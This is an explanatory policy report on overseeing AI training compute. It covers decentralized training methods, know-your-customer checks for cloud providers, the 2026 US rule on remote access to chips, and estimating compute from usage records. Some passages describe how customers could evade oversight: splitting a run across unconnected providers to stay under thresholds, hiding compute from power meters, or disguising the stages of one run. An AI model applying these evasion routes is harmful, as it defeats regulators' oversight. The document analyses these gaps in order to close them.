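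As well as losing time to waiting, a DiLoCo run produces a worse model from the same compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites research in which going from one site to eight hurt the model as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty grows by the same factor with each doubling of sites, two sites would need about 14% more compute to make up for it, far more than the 2.7% lost to waiting on the link. This estimate is rough, but it explains why a company with enough fiber might not use DiLoCo.

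### Overlapping and compressing the exchange

In the original DiLoCo, every site stops training during the exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them in turn while training continues. Each site receives the merged fragment a few steps later. With 24 fragments, the two sites in the example would exchange 8.3 gigabytes at a time, which takes 0.7 seconds over the 100 Gb/s link, well within the time of one step.

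Engineers can also send less data through quantization, which uses fewer bits for each number, or sparsification, which sends only some of the numbers. SparseLoCo does both. It sends the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each site stores what it didn't send and adds it to the changes of later rounds. In the two-site example, this reduces the exchange from 200 gigabytes to 2.7 gigabytes, which takes 22 seconds over a 1 Gb/s connection.

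Other methods change what the sites exchange or when they exchange it. DeMo sends only the fast-moving parts of the gradients, and *DeToNATION* extends it to models too large for one accelerator. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites' weights differ slightly after each round, so that part of the communication can happen during training.

With all-reduce, Streaming DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one. Google's newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), removes this wait. Each site sends its fragments to a central program, which merges those that arrive within a short grace period and gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens. If a site fails, the others keep training.

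The grace period matters when sites have different chips, as they might if a customer rents from two providers. On a mix of two TPU generations, the average score on text benchmarks was 54.4% when every site waited for the others and 51.4% when the run merged whatever had arrived first. With the grace period, the score was 55.3% and no site had to wait.

Google also simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average. With eight independent groups, goodput was 88%, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue when parts fail. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with 27%, but the 27% is for ordinary training that has to stop completely when parts fail. The simulated chips failed about six times as often as the GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 run, so the advantage on a real cluster would probably be smaller.

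### The largest public demonstrations

The best-known training runs over the internet come from start-ups that want to pool other people's chips. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo in 2024. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B with SparseLoCo, and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as the largest of its kind. Pluralis Research instead trained the model described in *Agora* by placing different layers on different machines and compressing the activations that passed between them, so participants could use consumer GPUs too small to hold the whole model.

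| Run | Model and data | Sites and links | Speed | Quality | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 sites with eight H100s each, over the internet | Chips computed for about 82% of the time | Similar to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with about as much compute | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 sites at a time with at least eight B200s each, over the internet | About 94.5% | Close to Llama 2 70B | 4.8 × 10²³ |
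| Google's test (April 2026) | 12 billion parameters | Four US regions, 2–5 Gb/s | Over 20 times faster than ordinary training on the same links | No separate score in the announcement | Not stated |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 330 machines on internet connections | 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster | Loss close to that of a centralized run | 2.6 × 10²² |

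The FLOP figures for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests. After further training for conversation, it solved 63.9% of a set of school math problems, compared with 79.0% for the centrally trained K2. The models had different data and training methods, so these scores don't show how much splitting the run reduced performance. Llama 2 is also from 2023, so a model that only matches it is far behind the frontier.

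Lidin and colleagues report bandwidth that doesn't fit their timing. They describe connections of at most 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, and an average of 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of training. But at their compression ratio, each site's update is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it would take 143 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other sites would take ten minutes. The real connections were probably faster. The run is good evidence that infrequent, compressed exchanges work for a 72-billion-parameter model, but weaker evidence that a slow internet connection is enough.

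Size alone is also weak evidence of a model's capability. A checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24.2% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%.

Google's controlled comparisons are better evidence on quality. With eight groups, Decoupled DiLoCo roughly matched ordinary training on benchmarks for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. In the announcement, the average scores were 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for ordinary training. These results are more encouraging than the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch AI cites. But benchmark averages can miss small differences, and a 9-billion-parameter model is very small by frontier standards.

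### Why answer generation is easier to split

Chips that generate answers for reinforcement learning can be at a remote site because they need little from the rest of the cluster besides the new weights. For the 100-billion-parameter model, the weights take up 200 gigabytes, while 10,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each take up about 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes per token.

Developers often let generation run two to five updates behind, according to Epoch AI, so the generation site doesn't have to wait for new weights. If the model updates every three minutes, even a 10 Gb/s link can deliver each version in 160 seconds, before the next one is ready. The chips that compute the updates exchange gradients as in pre-training, so they still need a fast interconnect or an algorithm such as DiLoCo.

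Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines connected over the internet to help post-train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating training samples took four times as much compute as updating the weights, so most of the work could run on machines with slow connections. Yet the company trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place, which suggests that a single cluster is still easier to use when available.

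### Will distributed runs catch up?

Epoch AI's figures imply that training Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. The gap may be larger for newer models. If the Astra run lasted 100 days, 100,000 GPUs would have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the speed and utilization that Epoch AI assumes for such chips. That is nearly 3,000 times Covenant-72B's total.

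The optimistic case is that internet training runs are growing faster than frontier runs. According to Epoch AI, the largest internet runs have grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with about fivefold per year recently for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is "no core technical blocker", though the company has a stake in people believing this.

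Epoch AI agrees that bandwidth probably won't be the limit, but doubts that these networks can gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, a 100-day run would reach about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A network that paid its participants might do better. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware of the same value could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

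Recent growth supports the sceptical view. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did some 15 months earlier, or roughly fivefold growth per year. That is no faster than frontier training compute is growing, although two runs are too few to establish a trend. Networks that train over the internet are unlikely to catch up this decade unless someone finds a way to pay for far more chips.

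But the shortage of volunteers doesn't limit a customer who can afford to rent several large clusters. Such a customer could use DiLoCo to train a model across them today. The main technical doubt is how much quality a much larger model would lose.

### What one site's records can show

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes single large data centers as a convenient place to govern AI because they are easy to detect and belong to few companies. If a run spans several sites, each site's records may show only part of it. Suppose a customer split the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter run, which needs 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, among ten providers. By the rough rule above, DiLoCo would raise the total by about 57%, but each provider would see only 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the undivided run. A verifier would have to combine records from several providers to estimate the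 total. Whether the run crossed a legal threshold could depend on how US rules treat linked data centers.

The part of a training run visible at one site depends on how the customer divides the work. With DiLoCo, every site has a complete copy of the model but only some of the training data. With the method in *Agora*, a site may have only a few of the model's layers. A site that only generates answers for reinforcement learning performs no weight updates.

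The traffic between sites may not reveal much either. Ordinary training over a private link produces a very large, regular flow of data. But in the two-site example, with SparseLoCo's compression and an exchange every 100 steps, each site would send only 2.7 gigabytes every ten minutes. That averages 36 Mb/s, which would hardly stand out in a data center's normal traffic.

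## Identifying the customer and meeting the legal duties

A provider may see only part of a training run from the machines at a single site, but it also knows who signed the contract and who pays the bill. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks start from that information and establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do with the chips.

Providers used to make such checks mostly for their own protection. Since November 19, 2026, a US export rule has made them nearly compulsory for data centers abroad that use advanced American AI chips. Whether a rental needs a license now depends on where the customer's owners are, how many chips the customer can use and, under one exception, what it uses them for.

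### A banking practice applied to compute

Banks have to verify their customers to make money laundering harder. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed the same requirement for companies that rent out AI compute in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Their main argument was that renting out a chip leaves more control than selling it. An exporter can't take back a chip that has reached the wrong buyer, but a provider knows how much compute each customer has and can cut it off at any time. A government could therefore allow small rentals and restrict large ones.

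Egan and Heim wanted the US government to set a compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers, and to adjust it as frontier models changed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along similar lines. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. They would also have had to report deals that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. The department hadn't finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty.

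### Checking a large customer

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a data center in Norway for 2,000 H100s for a year. A careful provider would go through six steps before handing over any machines:

1. Identity. The provider compares the company's registration papers and the names of its directors with official registers and sanctions lists. It confirms that the person signing may act for the company, and looks at where the money comes from. If another company pays the deposit, the provider has to find out why.
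2. Ultimate parent. The provider follows the chain of ownership upwards until there is no further company. It needs to know where that company has its headquarters, because a holding company registered in the Cayman Islands may be run from Shenzhen. In this example, the Cayman holding company has its management in Singapore.
3. Beneficial owners. These are the people who ultimately own or control the customer. Shareholdings alone can be misleading, since an investor with 10% of the shares may have the right to appoint most of the directors. Here, a founder who lives in Shanghai owns 60% of the holding company.
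4. Intended use. The customer states in writing whether it will train models, serve them to users or do something else, and for whom. The provider then asks whether the order fits. Two thousand H100s on a fast fabric would be an odd choice for a small online shop that wants to recommend products.
5. Intermediaries. The customer may plan to rent the chips on to others or train models for a client. If so, the provider repeats the first four steps for those companies.
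6. Renewed checks. The provider repeats the procedure at fixed intervals, and whenever the customer changes owners, asks for more chips or changes its plans.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide for data centers, adds that the contract should ban resale and use by restricted companies, and give the provider the right to audit, suspend and terminate. It also recommends tracking how much compute each customer group has across connected sites, because three subsidiaries of one company could otherwise each place an order that looks harmless.

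The provider can check much of what it learns in the first three steps against outside records, although some countries publish little about ownership. To assess the intended use, it must rely on what the customer says and its own sense of what is plausible. A dishonest customer with a convincing front company may well pass. The procedure also takes a lot of work, but few customers are large enough to need it. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, renting enough H100s to reach the new US threshold costs about $13 million a year.

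### The rentals behind the rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In October 2023 it extended the restriction to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, without stating whether renting chips to such a company counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips appeared to be free to rent them.

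INF Tech, a company in Shanghai, is the best-documented case. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought 32 GB200 racks, containing about 2,300 Nvidia chips, for INF Tech to use. The same month, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the online retailer Alibaba were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. Both newspapers relied partly on unnamed sources. Neither described the rentals as smuggling, and most lawyers seem to have thought such arrangements legal.

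Other cases rest on accusations. The US government has alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. US authorities have also spent more than a year investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia products, on suspicion of smuggling chips to China, as Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* reports. Megaspeed has said that it complies with export controls. If the suspicion is correct, the chips were physically taken to China, which was already illegal, and a rule on renting would do little to stop that.

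The trade figures don't distinguish between the two problems. NDTV Profit cites JPMorgan's finding that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began. But a billing address doesn't show where the chips went or who uses them.

### Who needs a license

The new rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's official replacement for "artificial intelligence". As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, on November 19, 2026, and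 the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, if it knows three things:

- The chip is going to a data center outside the United States.
- Customers of that data center can use, or will be able to use, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". TPP, short for total processing performance, measures a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips.
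- The access is "to or for" companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

"Knowing" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS decides on applications case by case and allows none of the usual license exceptions.

The Singapore customer's 2,000 H100s amount to 31.7 million TPP, well over the threshold. The case is difficult because the customer's founder is in Shanghai. Neither the company nor its parent is headquartered in China, so no license seems necessary under the wording above. But a note to the rule requires checks on whether persons in China own or control the customer, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that this note may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include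 control, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the license requirement covers companies that Chinese persons own or control. A cautious provider would ask BIS before signing.

BIS says the word "for" also extends the rule to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them or supplies models to it. Taken literally, this could include a European developer that rents chips in Norway and sells a Chinese firm access to its model. BIS is unlikely to want a license for every such sale, and the rule would be clearer if it set a limit.

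### Knowing the customer's customer

A company that sells chips to a foreign data center must now obtain the data center's KYC findings and be able to show them to BIS. If the data center refuses to answer, or can't, BIS treats this as a warning sign and presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. The seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping. This helps BIS regulate foreign companies it would struggle to inspect, because a data center that can't describe its customers may be unable to buy chips.

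But the seller still depends on what the data center tells it, and the data center depends on what its customers tell it. The rule is much better at exposing missing answers than false ones, because a customer's false answer can get past both the data center and the seller if it comes with plausible documents.

A seller that ships without a license must tell the recipient in writing that certain later uses will require one. Suppose a Norwegian data center has owned 5,000 H100s since 2025 and in March 2027 wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Those 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, and BIS counts the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" even though no chip moves. The data center needs a license even if it had no part in the original export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that data centers owned by American companies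 are not exempt.

A data center that provided this much compute to restricted companies before the rule must obtain a license within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the deadline as February 17, 2027. The penalty is oddly indirect, and WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licenses would lift.

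BIS also added a license requirement for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who uses them. Recipients with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. So an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without this license, but it still needs the other license to rent out more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies there.

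### Linked data centers

The rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", so a provider can't stay below the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips between two of its sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to work out whether BIS would count them together, and to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest.

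It is less clear whose compute the provider should add up. Suppose five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s at one site, for a combined 15.8 million TPP. National Law Review describes the threshold as covering access for restricted "companies", in the plural, which would put the site over it. Katten describes it as covering compute for a single company and recommends counting by customer group, which would leave all five far below it.

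The definition also leaves a gap for customers who use several providers. A company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, keeping every site just below the threshold, and train across all ten using the low-communication methods described in the previous section. BIS seems to have written the definition for providers that pool their own sites. Even if the ten sites counted as linked, each provider might not know about the other nine.

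The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are never exported, as National Law Review points out. This is a strange result, since a Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in Virginia gets the same computing power as one renting them in Norway. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would be much weaker than a license requirement. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

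Buying certain chips directly has become somewhat easier for Chinese companies. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China, including Nvidia's H200. To qualify, the Chinese buyer must have KYC procedures that prevent unauthorized remote access. The January rule thus covers outsiders using chips in China, unlike the November rule, which covers Chinese companies using chips elsewhere.

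### What 12 million TPP can train

A chip's TPP is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 reaches about 989.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). In 8-bit arithmetic it is twice as fast, but each operation has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same.

According to National Law Review's figures, a data center exceeds the threshold once it has 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. In whole racks, that means five GB200 NVL72s or four GB300 NVL72s. INF Tech's reported 32 racks would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

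To convert TPP into 16-bit training compute, divide by 16 and allow for utilization:

**FLOP per year = TPP / 16 × 10¹² × utilization × seconds per year**

At 40% utilization, 12,000,000 TPP yields 750,000 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year.

The amount of training that a given TPP represents depends on the chip and the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia designed the B300 to be especially fast in 4-bit arithmetic, which raises its TPP to 54,000, but in 16-bit arithmetic it is about as fast as a B200. A cluster of B300s at the threshold would therefore yield only about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year in 16-bit training. A customer who trained on H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, and still reached 40% of the higher peak, would get twice as many FLOP as in 16-bit.

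The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The developer, not the cloud provider, must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks.

This is how long a cluster of 758 H100s would need for several training runs, at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic:

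| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Any model at the EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| The invented model with 400 billion parameters | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 years |
| Grok 4, by Epoch AI's figures | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |
| GPT-6 Astra, if its run lasted 100 days | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | About 150 years |

The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from the usual formula, using the model's 37 billion active parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. A Chinese company could thus repeat that run on rented chips in a few months without a license, but DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024 and is now far behind the frontier. The 100,000 GPUs of the Astra run would total about 3.6 billion TPP, or 300 times the threshold, so no frontier run at a single foreign site could stay below it.

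WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let each customer import per year without a license. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule, and the new one formally rescinds it. BIS could have set the threshold many times higher if it wanted only to stop frontier pre-training, but it also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which needs far fewer chips. A few hundred H100s are enough to serve a capable model to many users or to adapt one for military work.

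The two kinds of threshold also require different information. A customer who rents 1,500 H100s for six months can do as much training as one who rents 750 for a year, but only the larger cluster exceeds 12 million TPP. The TPP threshold is crude, but a provider can apply it by counting chips, whereas the EU threshold can be applied only if somebody knows what the chips did.

### An exception that depends on the workload

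The US rule has one exception based on the type of work, so counting chips isn't enough there either if a customer claims it. No license is needed for compute that a restricted company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify, nor does a recommender that includes one.

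Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 5,000 H100s in Europe. If it uses them only to rank products, whoever relies on the exception has to give BIS the retailer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks that support the claimed use. If it also trains a shopping chatbot on them, the exception no longer applies and the arrangement needs a license, even if the owners, chips and contract are the same.

The retailer has an obvious reason to describe its work as recommendation. Some newer recommenders also use the same kind of neural network as language models, so the provider may need usage records to tell the two apart. Katten also found that BIS's introduction to the rule conflicts with the exception itself, because it gives data centers with recommender customers only 90 days before they too must have a license. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before they rely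 on it.

### The dispute over BIS's powers

BIS told cloud companies in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power was outside its rules, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law-firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it wasn't law when BIS issued its interim final rule on remote access. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

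The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can reply that it is still regulating chips. Export rules have long restricted what buyers may do with sensitive goods, and they define a transfer within a country to include a change in end use. On that view, a license for chips that will serve a Chinese company is what BIS calls "a logical extension of existing controls". Supporting a clearer law also does not prove that an agency lacked the power before.

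BIS's argument is strongest for new shipments, where there is an export to attach conditions to. It is weaker for the chips affected by the 90-day deadline, which have been abroad for years and whose use isn't changing. A court may not settle the matter soon, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law for challenging agency rules.

Even more contentiously, BIS now says its October 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China always covered some rentals. In its reading, a license was already required if a restricted company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or remotely used more than 50% of a data center's compute. It says companies that didn't get one "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

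This older restriction uses a different test from the new one, and a data center can fail either test alone:

| H100s at the site | Rented to a Chinese company | Share | TPP | Restriction that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | 2023 restriction, as BIS now reads it |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31.7 million | New rule |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 95 million | Both |

National Law Review calls the new reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about past deployments as "contestable". Their objection is persuasive. The words "for an entity" can mean what BIS says they mean, but nobody could have inferred a 50% test from them in 2023, when BIS's guidance on cloud computing suggested the opposite. A company that relied on that guidance now has to choose between reporting itself for conduct it thought was legal and hoping that BIS won't pursue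 the case. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before disclosing.

### Objections and changes since November

Companies object mainly to the cost and the uncertainty. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden on everyone from chip designers to cloud providers, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and how linked sites are counted as subjects for public comment. Nvidia said in July that the proposed restrictions could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The company has long argued that export controls drive Chinese customers towards Chinese chips.

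Supporters answer that the old arrangement made the sales restrictions easy to avoid. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Cloud Security Act, said that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". The supporters have the stronger argument on large rentals, because it makes little sense to forbid a company to own 10,000 chips but let it use 10,000 identical chips over the internet. Their argument doesn't address the complaints about unclear wording, but BIS could fix the wording in the final rule.

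Nvidia has begun to set its own conditions. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* cites a CNBC report that the company won't sell to customers who rent more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese companies. The 50% limit matches BIS's reading of the 2023 restriction, but meeting it doesn't satisfy the new rule. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's condition, but those chips would total more than six times the 12 million TPP threshold. The Standard adds that Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its chip-tracking technology. Tracking a chip's location could expose smuggling, but it doesn't reveal who is using the chip remotely.

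Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) described the rule in early December, when it was still in force in its original form. The Senate hadn't passed the Remote Access Security Act, though several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defense bill. If they succeed, the dispute over BIS's authority will matter much less for future rentals. Providers would still have to find out whether a customer that claims to be running a recommender system really is.

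## Reading usage records to estimate compute and recognize training

A provider can check some of what a customer says about its workload against records it already keeps for billing and maintenance. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that these records are probably enough for two tasks, without opening the customer's code or data. One is workload classification, inferring the kind of work, such as training or inference (running a finished model). The other is compute accounting, estimating how many FLOP the work used.

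Experiments from 2026 mostly support them on recognizing training, although only on small machines and in simulations. Compute estimates remain rough unless the provider can read counters on the chips, and many frontier customers rent in a way that prevents the provider from doing so.

### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that most already collected more than the bill requires, to keep clusters healthy and use them efficiently. How much a provider can collect depends on the form of rental:

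| Record | Ordinary VM | Bare metal | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type, number and hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power draw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic between servers | Yes | Yes, if the provider runs the network | Volume and timing, but not content |
| Storage traffic | Yes, for the provider's own storage | The same | Volume and timing, but not content |
| Chip activity counters | If the provider has software in the VM | Only with the customer's help | Only with the customer's help |
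| Code, training data and weights | No, under normal contracts | No | No |

Activity counters track measures such as how often a chip's arithmetic units are busy. Software reads them through the accelerator's driver. On bare metal, the customer runs the driver, so the provider needs a monitoring program on the customer's system to read the counters. The same is often true of VMs, because with PCIe passthrough the driver runs inside the VM. A provider that manages the customer's containers may already have such a program to spot failing chips.

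Confidential computing encrypts the VM's memory to keep the provider from reading it, so the provider gets readings taken inside the VM only if the customer shares them. Power meters and network switches still work because they are outside the VM.

### From billing hours to FLOP

Suppose a customer rents 4,096 H100s for 90 days. At their 16-bit peak of 989.5 trillion FLOP per second, the chips could perform:

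**4,096 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

No training run reaches the hardware's peak throughput. At 30% utilization the total is 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50% it is 1.6 × 10²⁵. The customer would cross the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at 32% utilization, which is ordinary for a training run, so the provider can't tell a regulator from the bill whether the customer crossed it.

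Billing hours are much better for ruling out that a customer reached a compute threshold. Even at peak throughput, this cluster needs more than 28 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, so a customer who had it for three weeks can't have reached that threshold on it at that precision.

Estimates at this stage depend heavily on the assumed figures. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. With the peak rate used here, about 38,000 would be enough. A regulator who based a reporting threshold on the higher number would miss many clusters capable of completing the run.

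The range widens further because an H100 doubles its speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which developers can use for some or most of a model's matrix multiplications. These are the possible totals for the same bill, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Arithmetic | 30% of peak | 40% of peak | 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16-bit | 0.95 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| Half the time in each format | 1.42 | 1.89 | 2.36 |
| All 8-bit | 1.89 | 2.52 | 3.15 |

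### What activity counters add

With counters, the provider can measure utilization instead of guessing it. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a method that needs only the share of time in which the chip's matrix units are active and the clock speed, with no change to the customer's software. If the units are active 45% of the time and the clock runs at 90% of the speed used to calculate the official peak, the chip reaches about 40.5% of that peak. For the 4,096 H100s, that gives 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

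This figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic. The method works for any number format, so the same readings are also consistent with 2.55 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. Some chips have counters that separate operations by format, which would show which format was used. Heim and colleagues say that providers rarely monitor a single customer in such detail, and that their terms of service would have to allow it explicitly.

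Counters also include operations that a developer would leave out of its own total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they recomputed activations. An extra 50% seems high, since recomputing all activations adds only about a third. Even so, if the customer here recomputed all of them, the measured 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP would include only 0.96 × 10²⁵ of the model's own computation, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. A reporting rule therefore has to specify whether recomputation counts toward the total.

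### Why a power meter is a poor substitute

Every operation uses energy, so a provider without counters might try to estimate compute from electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work an operator could hide from a perfectly accurate power meter, assuming it really did the work it declared.

The difficulty is that the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, none of which the meter shows. An operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on something else:

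**hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) + uncertainty about overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation**

Suppose a declared operation could plausibly use between 0.8 and 1.2 picojoules, and a hidden one as little as 0.5. Ignoring overhead, the operator could hide (1.2 − 0.8)/0.5 = 0.8 operations for every declared one, if the chips had time to perform them.

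On A100s, the upper bound on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared format. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. The bound combines worst cases that may not occur together, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 0.41 of that capacity. If that fraction held for the 4,096 H100s, the customer could hide 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU threshold. The bound fell to 0.059 only with much more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions.

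### Whose FLOP were they?

A cluster's total compute is only an upper limit for any one training run, because the customer might have trained ten small models or served users. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer who claims to use 80% of its compute for inference and 20% for training while the whole site works on one large training run. A cloud provider could notice this from network traffic. If servers that supposedly answer separate users keep exchanging data with all the others, they are probably working on the same job.

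In a harder case from the same source, a customer declares several training runs as unrelated when they are really successive stages of a single run. Storage records might help here, because continuing a run requires loading a checkpoint, whereas a new model starts from random weights. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the checkpoint takes up several terabytes. A large read at the start of a supposedly new run gives the provider a reason to ask about it, but isn't proof, because the customer may be adapting a published model.

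### What different kinds of work look like

Classification relies on patterns that different kinds of work leave in the records:

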